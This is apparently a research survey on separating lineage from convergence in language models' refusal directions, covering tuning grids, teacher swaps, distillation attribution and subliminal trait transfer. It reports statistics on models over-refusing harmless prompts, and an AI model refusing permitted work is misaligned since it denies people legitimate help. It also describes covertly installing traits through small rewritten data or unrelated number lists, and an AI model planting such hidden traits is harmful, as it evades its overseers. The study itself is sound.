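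A released model trained on a restricted corpus needs the same checks as a home-made corpus, plus a few more. Its developer may have chosen a different tokenizer and budget, which reintroduces the confounds that training from scratch was meant to avoid. A weight test can confirm that it did not start from another released model. Its corpus may include synthetic text, added because old or openly licensed writing is scarce. The chat version of a period-limited model is especially suspect. Historical text contains no chatbot conversations, so the developer had to get examples elsewhere, and a modern assistant is the easiest source. Comparisons should therefore use the base version. The best way to use a restricted model is often to train a partner for it on the experimenter's own general corpus, with the same architecture, tokenizer and number of tokens. This halves the number of corpora to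 prepare, but the borrowed model still provides only one seed.

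## Chat-tuning matched base models on independent data

Researchers studying refusal in models trained from scratch have to chat-tune them. Chat-tuning costs far less than pretraining, and researchers can repeat it many times from the same starting weights. They can therefore vary the base model and the tuning data separately to study how each influences refusal.

Comparing released assistants does not separate shared lineage from convergent learning. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour is more stable within model families than between them, even across several generations and sizes, and suggests that post-training objectives matter more than scale. But models in a family tend to share their developer, pretraining sources and safety data, any of which could explain the stability.

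### Crossing base models with tuning sets

The design is a grid. Each row is a base model, each column is a tuning set, and the experimenter tunes a fresh copy of every base on every set. Four sets cover the main sources:

- conversations that people wrote, including refusals of harmful requests;
- answers from a teacher model, A;
- answers from a teacher model, B, whose developer has no known link to A's;
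- conversations from another group of human writers, with no safety examples.

No two chat-tuning datasets share prompts, writers or a teacher model. Everything else stays fixed, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's), the system prompt, the number of examples, the mix of topics, the learning rate and the number of steps. The base models should have separate training histories. OLMo 2 and TinyLlama are candidates, although they were probably pretrained on some of the same web documents.

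Any two of the tuned models then fall into one of these groups:

| Pair of tuned models | Similarity | What the pair still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Same base, same set, different seeds | S_both | Everything except chance in tuning |
| Same base, different sets | S_base | Starting weights and pretraining documents |
| Different bases, same set | S_data | Tuning documents |
| Different bases, different sets | S_neither | Template, task, and any link the experimenter missed |

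The difference S_both − S_base isolates the effect of sharing tuning data, and S_both − S_data isolates the effect of sharing a base model. S_neither measures the similarity that remains when the models share neither, so the amount by which S_neither exceeds the floor is the evidence for convergence.

All four numbers have to come from one measure. Raw cosine works only for two copies of the same base. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, averaged each model's refusal directions over its middle layers and compared the results by cosine. Fine-tuned versions of an assistant scored 0.68 to 0.93 against their parent, while eight independently trained models scored below 0.01 against one another on average. Separate random starts would give near-zero cosines even if every model represented refusal identically, so these scores do not establish Xu and Sheng's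 conclusion that the fingerprint is unique to each family. A Mantel correlation between several refusal directions, or the effect of a direction after a fitted rotation, works for all four kinds of pair.

Their data also happen to include one base model tuned on two different datasets. DeepSeek built its distilled 8-billion-parameter model by tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 base on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Its refusal vector has a cosine similarity of 0.57 with that of a compressed copy of Meta's assistant. The shared base evidently makes the vectors somewhat similar, but the different post-training removes much of the agreement.

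The two influences need not add up. The interaction between them is

I = S_both − S_base − S_data + S_neither.

Suppose the four similarities are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50. Changing the data lowers similarity by 0.05, changing the base lowers it by 0.10, and changing both lowers it by 0.40. The interaction I is −0.25, so sharing either the base or the data is nearly enough to keep the models alike, and changing one at a time would hide the effect of lineage. If the values are 0.90, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50, I is +0.30, and the models match closely only when they share both. In that case, the tuning data change something particular to each base. If I is near zero, the two contributions add.

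Behaviour can show an interaction too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tuned three base models with three methods: plain supervised tuning, supervised tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They counted refusals of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Base model | Before tuning (%) | Plain supervised (%) | With reasoning (%) | ORPO (%) |
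|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Adding reasoning cut mistaken refusals by 16.8 points in Llama, 35.2 in Gemma and 38.4 in Qwen. ORPO produced the fewest mistaken refusals in Llama, while reasoning produced the fewest in the other two, so the best method depended on the base model. The confidence intervals, up to about six points either way, come from resampling and do not account for random variation between training runs. Claiming an interaction between method and base model therefore requires several training seeds for each combination. Rates near zero also distort interactions, because a base model that makes few mistaken refusals to begin with has little room to improve.

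Some interactions appear only late in post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been pretrained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics, or safety text made of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques. All six then went through identical supervised tuning, after which they scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and capability.

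Identical preference training (DPO, which like ORPO learns from pairs of answers) then made the two copies diverge. Averaged over three seeds, the copy trained on web text lost 32.2 points of refusal and the copy trained on safety text lost 24.0. An experimenter who stopped after supervised tuning would have concluded that these bases were interchangeable. The safety text protected refusal only when it came last, and the protection shrank to almost nothing when the extra text was only a few hundredths of a percent of earlier training. Lu and colleagues found the same effect in a Pythia model.

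Most assistants go through several stages of post-training, and comparing only the finished models doesn't separate the effects of those stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains each model in five ways, using supervised tuning alone or following it with preference training, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. Running all five for every cell of the grid would take a lot of compute. A compromise that takes less is to compare models after supervised tuning and again after one fixed round of preference training.

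### Estimating refusal and persona directions

The refusal direction at a given layer is the difference between two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

Experimenters usually read the activations at the last token before the model's answer. The requests should not appear in any of the tuning sets, because a model may react differently to requests it has seen. To compare the lengths of these vectors between models, Nguyen and colleagues divide each by the average length of an activation at that layer.

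The estimated direction depends somewhat on the prompts. *RAS* (2026) computed it for a Llama model from five prompt sets, and the cosine between pairs of results averaged 0.939 (standard deviation 0.037). Two tuned copies whose directions have a cosine of 0.93 may therefore not differ. Each grid needs its own estimate of the cosine that changing only the prompts produces.

The subtraction also mixes recognising that a request is harmful with preparing to decline it. Also reading activations at the end of the user's text helps to separate the two. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, applied the subtraction to released checkpoints of OLMo 2. The resulting vector had almost no influence on refusal in the base model, but it did influence refusal after supervised tuning. Models tuned without safety examples will also produce some vector, so the experimenter has to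 check that strengthening it increases refusals more than strengthening a random vector does.

Models can also learn to refuse at different speeds on different tuning sets. After a fixed number of steps, one copy may refuse 90% of harmful requests and another 40%, and the difference in their directions may only reflect how far training has gone. Labunets avoided this problem in a fine-tuning experiment by stopping each run at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the requests. A grid should report results both at a fixed number of steps and with this stopping rule, because stopping early also changes how much of the tuning set each model has been trained on.

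A persona direction comes from the model's reading of answers instead of requests:

p = (mean activation on answers that show the trait) − (mean activation on neutral answers to the same prompts).

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) estimated such directions for traits including cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence, with GPT-4.1-mini writing both kinds of answer. The cheerfulness direction may therefore partly capture how that model writes cheerful text. Comparing it with a direction estimated from human-written answers would show how much.

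The persona direction p shows how a model represents a trait, but not how strongly the model has it. To measure that strength, an experimenter can project the model's own answers onto p and see where the average falls between the neutral and trait examples. If the average projection is 2 for neutral answers, 10 for cheerful ones and 4 for the model's own, the model is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 25%, of the way from neutral to cheerful. Unlike raw projections, this ratio has no units, so it can be compared across bases.

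### Refusals of different kinds

A single refusal direction per model is too coarse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimated one direction for each of its 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma's 9-billion-parameter chat model. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals on safety grounds clustered apart from those about missing information or abilities the model lacks. The cosines are approximate because the directions came from as few as 32 requests of each type, which lowers them, and most directions used the same pool of harmless requests, which raises them.

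Strengthening any of the 11 directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, including how often it refused harmless requests. The choice of direction instead affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Sparse autoencoders showed a core of features that many kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features specific to a few. A model can therefore have one general refusal mechanism and still arrange its kinds of refusal differently from another model.

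Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled wording more tightly. They built 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. For example, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who does not exist and another for that of a real private person, each paired with a nearly identical prompt that the model should answer. The directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Son and colleagues measured this similarity at the layer where it was highest, which inflates the figure, but tighter matching may also explain why it is higher than in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

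A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised refusals for lack of knowledge 80 to 86% of the time, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge recognised safety refusals only 58 to 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The tuning set without safety examples may still contain answers such as "I don't have access to live data". If it does, the model practises a related kind of refusal and may learn part of what all refusals have in common. The experimenter should remove all refusals from this set, or keep the harmless kinds and record that they are there. The other three sets need similar proportions of each kind of refusal. If one teacher mostly declines requests about weapons and another mostly declines medical questions, the average refusal directions will differ because of the topics.

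### How repeated first words shape refusal

Assistants often decline with the same few words, and Labunets studied in August 2026 how this affects their internals. During training, a model adjusts its final activation so that the correct next word becomes more probable. For the first word of a refusal, r, the gradient with respect to that activation is

g = −w_r + Σ p_k w_k,

where w_k is the model's output vector for word k and p_k is the probability it currently gives that word. Training moves against the gradient and thus towards w_r. If every refusal in the tuning set starts with "I", every harmful request pushes the activation towards the same vector.

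Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank. For a matrix with one row per request, this is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It equals 1 when all rows lie along one direction and grows as they spread out. For the table recording each refusal's first word, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word. If 80% of refusals start with "I", it is 1.25. If 16 first words are equally common, it is 16.

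The internals of OLMo 2's assistant version fit this account. Labunets took activations on 60 harmful requests and subtracted the average activation on harmless ones. The differences had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, and the changes in activation from a simulated training step on refusals had similar ranks. In the last layer, the main directions of these changes overlapped with the main refusal directions more than the directions of changes from other kinds of answer did. In layer 7, one of the layers where the refusal direction has most effect on behaviour, the overlap was smaller and depended more on which requests Labunets used than on the kind of answer. The data from that layer therefore do not show that refusal text in particular shaped the geometry.

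Labunets tested whether varied refusal openings cause refusal to spread over more dimensions. He paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different words and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version. More varied openings produced higher stable ranks in the middle and later layers, and the single averaged direction accounted for less of the model's refusal behaviour. These results support the causal claim, but the experiment was small and used one model that had already learned to refuse during its original post-training, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a model learning to refuse for the first time.

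### Whether shared phrasing is a lineage channel

If repeated openings concentrate refusal in a few dimensions, many assistants could have a one-dimensional refusal mechanism without a common ancestor. Training on refusals that all start with "No" would produce the same low rank as training on refusals that all start with "I". Labunets's result therefore weakens the argument that a single refusal direction in many model families is evidence of a common teacher. It also suggests another reason why Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 of their models.

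Shared phrasing could make refusal directions more alike in orientation across models. The gradient contains the vector for the particular word being learned, so two copies of one base that learn to start with "I" should move towards the same vector, while a copy that learns "No" should move towards a different one. A rotation that aligns two different bases would probably also bring their vectors for "I" close together. However, Labunets did not compare directions between models tuned on the same phrase.

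A shared refusal phrase looks the same whether it comes from shared lineage or convergence. Developers may have copied it from a chatbot's answers, which would make the chatbot a common teacher, or their writers may have used it because English speakers often decline with "I", in which case the models converged on a habit of the language.

An experimenter can test whether phrasing carries similarity from a teacher with four more tuning sets on one base:

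1. Teacher A's refusals as written.
2. Teacher A's refusals with varied openings and the rest unchanged.
3. Human refusals as written.
4. Human refusals with teacher A's usual opening.

If set 4's direction is much closer to set 1's than set 3's is, the opening accounts for part of the similarity. If set 2 still gives nearly the same direction as set 1, something else in the teacher's answers matters more. Both can be true, so all four sets are necessary.

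A simpler check is to count the first words of refusals. If f_k and g_k are the shares of refusals in two sets that start with word k, the overlap is the sum over k of the smaller of f_k and g_k. For example, if teacher A starts 90% of refusals with "I" and 10% with "Sorry", and human writers start 50% with "I", 20% with "Sorry" and 30% with other words, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Comparing the overlap with the similarity of the refusal directions for every pair of sets shows whether phrasing could explain the pattern.

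### Training method as a separate factor

The tuning method can also change the refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues found that their three methods produced directions that differed from the base model's and from one another. In all three model families, the directions from plain supervised tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from tuning with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine between the plain supervised and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the later layers.

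Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training method, but their data also differed slightly between methods. Tuning with reasoning adds text to the answers, and ORPO needs a rejected answer for each prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. The two kinds of supervised tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction set that an OpenAI model wrote, and 4,000 from a safety collection called BeaverTails. They also noticed that the methods' directions partly converged again in Gemma's middle layers. They suggest this may be because Gemma was distilled from a larger model, but they did not test it.

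In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families for repetitive text and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), but not refusal. For each behaviour, they identified the few dimensions of a model's activations that separate text showing the behaviour from text that does not. Supervised tuning moved and rotated these dimensions considerably, while training on rewards mostly kept them and changed how often or how strongly the model used them.

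If refusal works the same way, the supervised tuning set should have the most influence on its geometry. Labunets found that OLMo 2's refusal directions after supervised tuning were closely aligned with those of the final assistant, which fits this pattern. But this is only one model, and its later training stages differed in data as well as method. A grid that compares data sources therefore has to use the same training method in every cell, and its results may not hold for a different method.

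### Hidden links between the tuning sets

Any undeclared link between tuning sets raises S_neither and makes convergence look stronger than it is. Human-written sets are the most obvious risk, because their writers may use a chatbot. A small amount of chatbot text is enough to matter. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a supervised tuning set and did the same to 5% of the preference data. Training a Llama model on both installed each of five traits. One trait was a habit of mentioning goblins, which appeared in half of the answers on one set of test tasks.

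As with web text, the safest screen is to use only writing collected before late 2022. For newer text, the experimenter can check whether any candidate teacher predicts it better than known human text on similar topics, because a model usually predicts its own writing unusually well. The experimenter can also deliberately mix teacher A's answers into the human set at rates of 1% and 5%, and measure how much closer the resulting model gets to A's student. If 5% raises similarity by 0.04, a suspected leak of 1% is unlikely to explain a similarity 0.20 above the floor.

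Training on a dataset can also change a model in ways the dataset's label doesn't suggest. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, then predicted how preference training would change the model. One version of the method explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). In Dolci, the OLMo project's open post-training data, they found examples that rewarded answering unsafe requests, and the model's safety score fell after training on them. Running the same audit on every dataset in a grid would show whether two supposedly independent sets reward the same features.

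Shared annotation guidelines are harder to classify. Suppose two groups of writers follow the same list of forbidden topics. Models tuned on their data share no weights, documents or teacher, so their similarity isn't lineage under the strict definition, but it isn't independent discovery either. The experimenter should collect the instructions each group received and sort all the harmful requests into categories that neither group used. The experimenter can also give one group different rules and test the models on requests where the rules conflict, such as questions about drug doses. If the models still represent those requests alike, the guidelines cannot be the reason.

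A fixed chat template keeps the format the same across cells, but it also gives every model the same markers just before the answer, where experimenters usually read refusal. Son and colleagues had a similar problem because their two kinds of refusal used the same wording. They compared how similar the two refused prompts were with how similar the two answerable ones were. The answerable pairs were more alike at every layer in all six models, so shared wording did not explain the similarity between refusals. In the grid, the corresponding check is to repeat some cells with a second template and system prompt. If models with different templates are clearly less alike than models with the same one, the template was contributing to the similarity.

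Some base models were probably pretrained on assistant transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen's base model refused 17.2% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6.0% for Llama's and 0.4% for Gemma's. They detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so Qwen's higher rate suggests that its pretraining data contained assistant text, although the phrases could have other sources. The simplest check is to give each base model plain questions, count stock refusals, and compare the result with a base model trained on text from before 2022. If the pretraining corpus is public, the experimenter can search it directly.

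Testing the finished assistants is not a substitute, since the copies in Lu and colleagues' experiment behaved alike after supervised tuning and differed only after preference training. Inferring from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular document also works poorly. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared OLMo 2 models trained once on particular documents with matched models that had not seen them, then gave both the same post-training. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected 3.7% of seen documents after supervised tuning and 4.8% after preference training. A test that pools thousands of transcripts is more likely to work.

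### How close published studies come

No published study appears to run the full grid. Nguyen and colleagues come closest, with three bases and three training methods, but did not vary the source of the tuning data. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference-training methods in three model families, so the main variable was again the method. Son and colleagues trained three families on the same refusal data, but started from finished assistants that their developers had already trained to refuse. Lu and colleagues varied the base and kept the tuning data fixed, and Labunets varied the wording of refusals in a single model. A study that tuned two or three bases on human-written data and on answers from two unrelated teachers would be the first to measure S_neither for refusal.

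## Changing the teacher model

In a grid of base models and independent tuning sets, the tuning sets differ in their prompts as well as in who wrote the answers, so a gap between the resulting models does not isolate the teacher's contribution. Two narrower experiments separate the teacher's effect from that of the prompts. The first keeps the base model and prompts fixed and swaps the teacher, to see which of the student's features change with the teacher. The second gives every teacher the same trait and varies what teacher and student have in common, to test whether a teacher's influence depends on shared starting weights.

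### Swapping the teacher on one base

The experimenter chooses one base model and a few thousand prompts, some of them harmful, and collects an answer to every prompt from four sources: teacher A, teacher B (from a developer with no known link to A's), human writers, and the base model. The experimenter then trains several fresh copies of the base model on each set of answers, varying the seed but keeping the template and number of steps the same. All the students start from the same weights, so their refusal directions can be compared directly by cosine similarity.

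Students trained on human answers show what the feature looks like when no teacher model is involved. Students trained on the base model's own outputs show how much fine-tuning changes a model without adding a new ancestor. Base models seldom decline requests, so these outputs will contain few refusals. Students trained on them may therefore have no working refusal direction, but they are still useful for measuring drift.

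The main comparison is between students of one teacher and students of different teachers:

teacher effect = S(A, A) − S(A, B),

where S(A, A) is the average similarity between two students of teacher A with different seeds, and S(A, B) is the average between a student of A and a student of B. Suppose S(A, A) is 0.92, S(A, B) is 0.74, and the similarity between A's students and the human-taught ones is 0.70. The choice of teacher then accounts for 0.18. The two teachers' students are also barely closer to each other than A's students are to the human-taught ones, so there is little sign that A and B passed on something from an ancestor of their own. The remaining 0.70 is not a measure of convergence, because all the students inherited the same base. To find out how much of it comes from the base, the experimenter has to repeat the swap on a second base with a separate history.

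It also helps to compare each student with the teachers themselves. A student can become more like its teacher only because it has become a better assistant, in which case it will also resemble assistants it never learned from. Using both teachers removes this effect:

swap score = ½ [ s(A′, A) + s(B′, B) − s(A′, B) − s(B′, A) ],

where A′ is a student of A, B′ is a student of B, and s is any similarity measure that allows for different activation spaces. If the students score 0.70 and 0.75 with their own teachers and 0.60 and 0.55 with each other's, the swap score is 0.15. A teacher that every model happens to resemble adds the same amount to a positive and a negative term, so it cancels out.

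Teachers also differ in what they refuse and how long their answers are. As in the grid, the training sets need a similar mix of refusals. One remedy is to keep only the prompts on which all the sources except the base model agreed whether to refuse, and to match the length of the answers. This selection favours clear-cut requests, so results on the full set should also be reported.

### Style that survives later training

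Before comparing internals, the experimenter should check that each teacher left a mark on its students. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* presents a method for this, SCOUT, that needs only text from the student and from each candidate teacher:

1. Put the same prompts to the student and to every candidate.
2. Replace each word of the answers with its part of speech, and count the runs of three, four and five tags.
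3. Average each candidate's counts into a profile, and drop the 15% of patterns that the candidates use at the most similar rates.
4. Measure how far the student's answers lie from each profile, as 1 minus the cosine.
5. Subtract the typical distance between the other candidates and that profile, and divide by the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest result is the suspected teacher.

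Step 5 matters because some models write much like all the others. In an invented example, a student is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.32 from candidate B. The other candidates are on average 0.28 from A and 0.40 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. Subtracting the average from the student's distance and dividing by the spread gives scores of +0.4 for A and −1.6 for B, so SCOUT picks B although A is nearer. When the two best scores are close, it names no candidate.

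*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* describes a controlled test in which auditors examine students straight after distillation, with the true teacher either among the candidates or left out. The auditor should name the teacher if it is present and abstain if it is not. A teacher swap needs the same check, and the auditor should also abstain for the human-taught students.

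The other test uses twelve descendants of DeepSeek-R1 that got their weights from Qwen's mathematics models. Other groups made them by further training two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Ten of the descendants were trained on rewards or self-play with no more R1 text, and two saw R1's answers again. The researchers compared SCOUT with a classifier trained on part-of-speech patterns, two language models that acted as judges, and DistillDetect, which measures how much more likely the candidates' text has become compared with an earlier checkpoint. The table shows how many of the twelve each method attributed to R1.

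| Method | Mathematics prompts (two sets) | Conversation prompts (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| DistillDetect, with the checkpoint from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| DistillDetect, with the already distilled parent | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Mistral model as judge | 12 and 11 | 0 and 1 |
| Solar model as judge | 12 and 12 | 1 and 1 |

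SCOUT also attributed both distilled parents, but neither of the original Qwen models, to R1, so distillation introduced the signature. It was less reliable on single prompts, where R1 was the best match 71 to 85% of the time. The twelve descendants all inherited their weights from the two parents, so they show that two signatures survived twelve different training histories, not that SCOUT succeeded in twelve independent cases. Since every student in this test had the same teacher, the test cannot show how well SCOUT separates students of R1 from students of another model.

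The signature counts only grammatical patterns, so it is evidence of lineage and not of a shared refusal direction.

### Habits that follow the teacher

*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do instead of how they write. It tested agents, which are models that complete tasks by calling software tools, on simulated customer-service requests for airlines, shops and telephone companies. An agent has to call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, but looking up the booking first to double-check is optional. Optional habits are better evidence of a common source because the task does not force them.

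Yang and colleagues treated a tool as mandatory if every model that completed the task used it, and left mandatory tools out of the comparison. Including them raised the agreement on tools between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from other companies by 12.2 points on average. This increase is a simple case of convergent learning, since all the successful models faced the same task. Their Action Graph Similarity averages the agreement on optional tools with two other scores, one for the order in which an agent checks, confirms and retries, and one for how it reuses the output of earlier calls.

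They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's task records and measured its similarity to Claude, the teacher, and to DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training. They also computed a cruder score, graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one agent's sequence of calls into another's.

| Measure | Compared with | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
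| Action Graph Similarity | Claude (teacher) | 0.59 | 0.72 | +0.13 |
| Action Graph Similarity | R1 (control) | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Graph edit similarity | Claude (teacher) | 0.42 | 0.65 | +0.23 |
| Graph edit similarity | R1 (control) | 0.39 | 0.59 | +0.20 |

On the cruder score, the student's similarity to its teacher rose by 0.23, more than on Action Graph Similarity. But its similarity to R1, the control model, rose almost as much, so only 0.03 of the rise is specific to the teacher. The most likely reason is that the student got better at the tasks and so came to use the tools that any competent agent uses. On Action Graph Similarity, the student's similarity to its teacher rose by 0.13 and its similarity to R1 fell by 0.05, so the teacher-specific part is 0.18. Without the control model, the experiment would have wrongly favoured the cruder score.

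Yang and colleagues ran only half of a teacher swap. They did not train a second copy of the student on R1's records, so there is no swap score, and the result rests on one student and one teacher. The missing half matters for their other finding, about released models. Among 16 models from companies other than Anthropic, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 in thinking mode was the most similar to Claude (82.7%, against 83.0% for Anthropic's Opus 4.1). They take this as a sign of inheritance, but nobody has tested this by varying Kimi-K2's training data.

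Similarity in wording is also partly separate from similarity in habits. Yang and colleagues had a language model rate how similarly the agents phrase their replies, and across the 16 models this rating had a correlation of only 0.49 with Action Graph Similarity.

### Why students need not share the teacher's features

A student could copy its teacher's phrasing and habits using its own internal features. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) with pairs of students that had the same architecture and training settings. In each pair, one student learned from the teacher's probabilities (soft labels) and the other from the true answers. They used CKA to compare each student's features just before the output layer with the teacher's.

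In image classification, the distilled student was more similar to the teacher than the ordinary student was, especially when both had little data. The researchers also trained three distilled and three ordinary students from different starting weights on the same small part of an image collection. Pairs of distilled students were clearly more alike than any other pairs. So a teacher can make students converge internally even though they see only its outputs and begin from different weights. However, soft labels from any source might make students more alike, and the experiment used only one teacher. Testing whether the students had moved towards this teacher in particular would require a second one.

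In language, by contrast, small GPT-style models trained on books often became less similar to the teacher through distillation than through training on the actual next words. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that distillation may work through a different mechanism in language, but leave the question open. One possible reason is that the student trained on actual next words learned the same task from the same kind of books as the teacher, which already gives the two a lot in common.

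The language finding covers one layer of small models trained from scratch, so we cannot use it to predict what happens to a refusal direction in the middle of a chat model. Soft labels carry more of a teacher's information than text does, but even they did not reliably make a language student's features more like the teacher's, so it is not safe to assume that training on text would. The students also did not fully reproduce the teacher's outputs, as their top choices never fully matched the teacher's.

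A teacher-swap experiment therefore needs to measure style, behaviour and internal features separately. If teacher A's students write like A and refuse what A refuses, but their refusal directions are as close to those of B's students as to one another's, then they inherited A's style and refusal decisions but not the refusal direction, which most likely came from the base model that both groups share.

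### Passing on a trait through unrelated data

The second design keeps the trait the same and changes the relation between teacher and student. It relies on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. They made a teacher model prefer a certain animal, had it write lists of numbers, removed anything that referred to the animal, and trained a student on the numbers. The student came to prefer the same animal. The effect suits a study of lineage because the numbers have no visible connection to the trait, so the student cannot simply be learning it from their content.

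Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason why shared starting weights should matter. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student both begin from weights θ₀, and training on the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input x, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives that says how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

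Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The inner product of this change with the teacher's is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student never moves against the direction in which the teacher moved, even if x is a list of numbers. If Δ was itself a training step towards loving owls, the student's step also lowers the loss on loving owls, to a first approximation.

When the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, the gap between their outputs also reflects every other difference between the models, and the student's J is a different matrix. The guarantee then no longer applies, but this does not mean that transfer will fail.

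Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, used the effect to study what students inherit internally. They gave some teachers an animal preference through written instructions and others through steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations at one layer. Students of both kinds of teacher acquired the preference. The researchers then averaged the difference between a student's activations and the original model's on neutral lists of numbers. In the student of a steered teacher, this difference closely matched the steering vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where they had applied it. The student of a prompted teacher acquired the preference at least as well but had no such peak at any layer.

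Two students can thus share a trait but represent it differently. However, Hadley and Gultepe compared the prompted teacher's student with a steering vector that its teacher had never received. The comparison shows that the two kinds of student differ, but not whether the prompted teacher's student copied something from its own teacher's activations.

### Varying what teacher and student share

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran the design at scale with small base models. Each hard-label experiment has five steps:

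1. Fine-tune a copy of a base model on 50 sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the same animal.
2. Have this teacher continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and keep 10,000 well-formed continuations.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of another base model, or of the same one, on these numbers.
4. Measure the probability that the student assigns to the animal on 50 unseen openings.
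5. Subtract the result for a control student, which trained in the same way on numbers from the untuned version of the teacher.

The control in step 5 serves the same purpose as the base model's own outputs in the teacher swap. It removes the effects that training on any numbers would have on a model.

Most of the base models came from PolyPythia and DataDecide. PolyPythia contains variants of the 160-million-weight Pythia model. Some keep the original starting weights but shuffle the order of the training text, and others change both. DataDecide contains one-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on different corpora, and those with the same seed share starting weights. The researchers also paired Pythia models of different sizes, and Pythia with OLMo. The table gives gains in percentage points of probability.

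| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: starting weights, with reordered data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: data order, with new starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: the same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
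| OLMo: starting weights, with another corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: corpus, with new starting weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia with OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Some transfer occurred in every row. Distillation also raised the probability of the chosen animal specifically. In students of the same model, that probability rose by 29 to 47 points on average, while the combined probability of nine other animals fell slightly.

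PolyPythia also includes models that were meant to keep Pythia's data order and change only the starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that the released versions of these models begin with new weights, but that the original Pythia weights have replaced them by the first saved step. The finished models confirm this. Some rows of a model's input table stand for tokens that never occur in the training text, so training shrinks these rows without changing their direction. In the finished models, they still point in the same direction as in the original Pythia, with a cosine above 0.999999997. The models therefore share both starting weights and data order with the original, and Tang and colleagues trained replacements. The PolyPythia variants that change both starting weights and data order passed the check on starting weights.

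They also retrained the original Pythia model with the same starting weights and data order, but on different hardware. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as transfer between models that had the same starting weights but saw the data in a different order. Small numerical differences add up during training, so using the same seed and data doesn't guarantee the same model.

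### The exceedance test and what the medians cover

Tang and colleagues tried many settings for both teachers and students, and most settings for unrelated pairs had no effect. An average over all runs could hide a real effect in a minority of them, so they counted exceedances, which are treated students that scored higher than the best control. For each pair of base models and each animal, the best control was the control student with the highest probability for that animal under any training settings.

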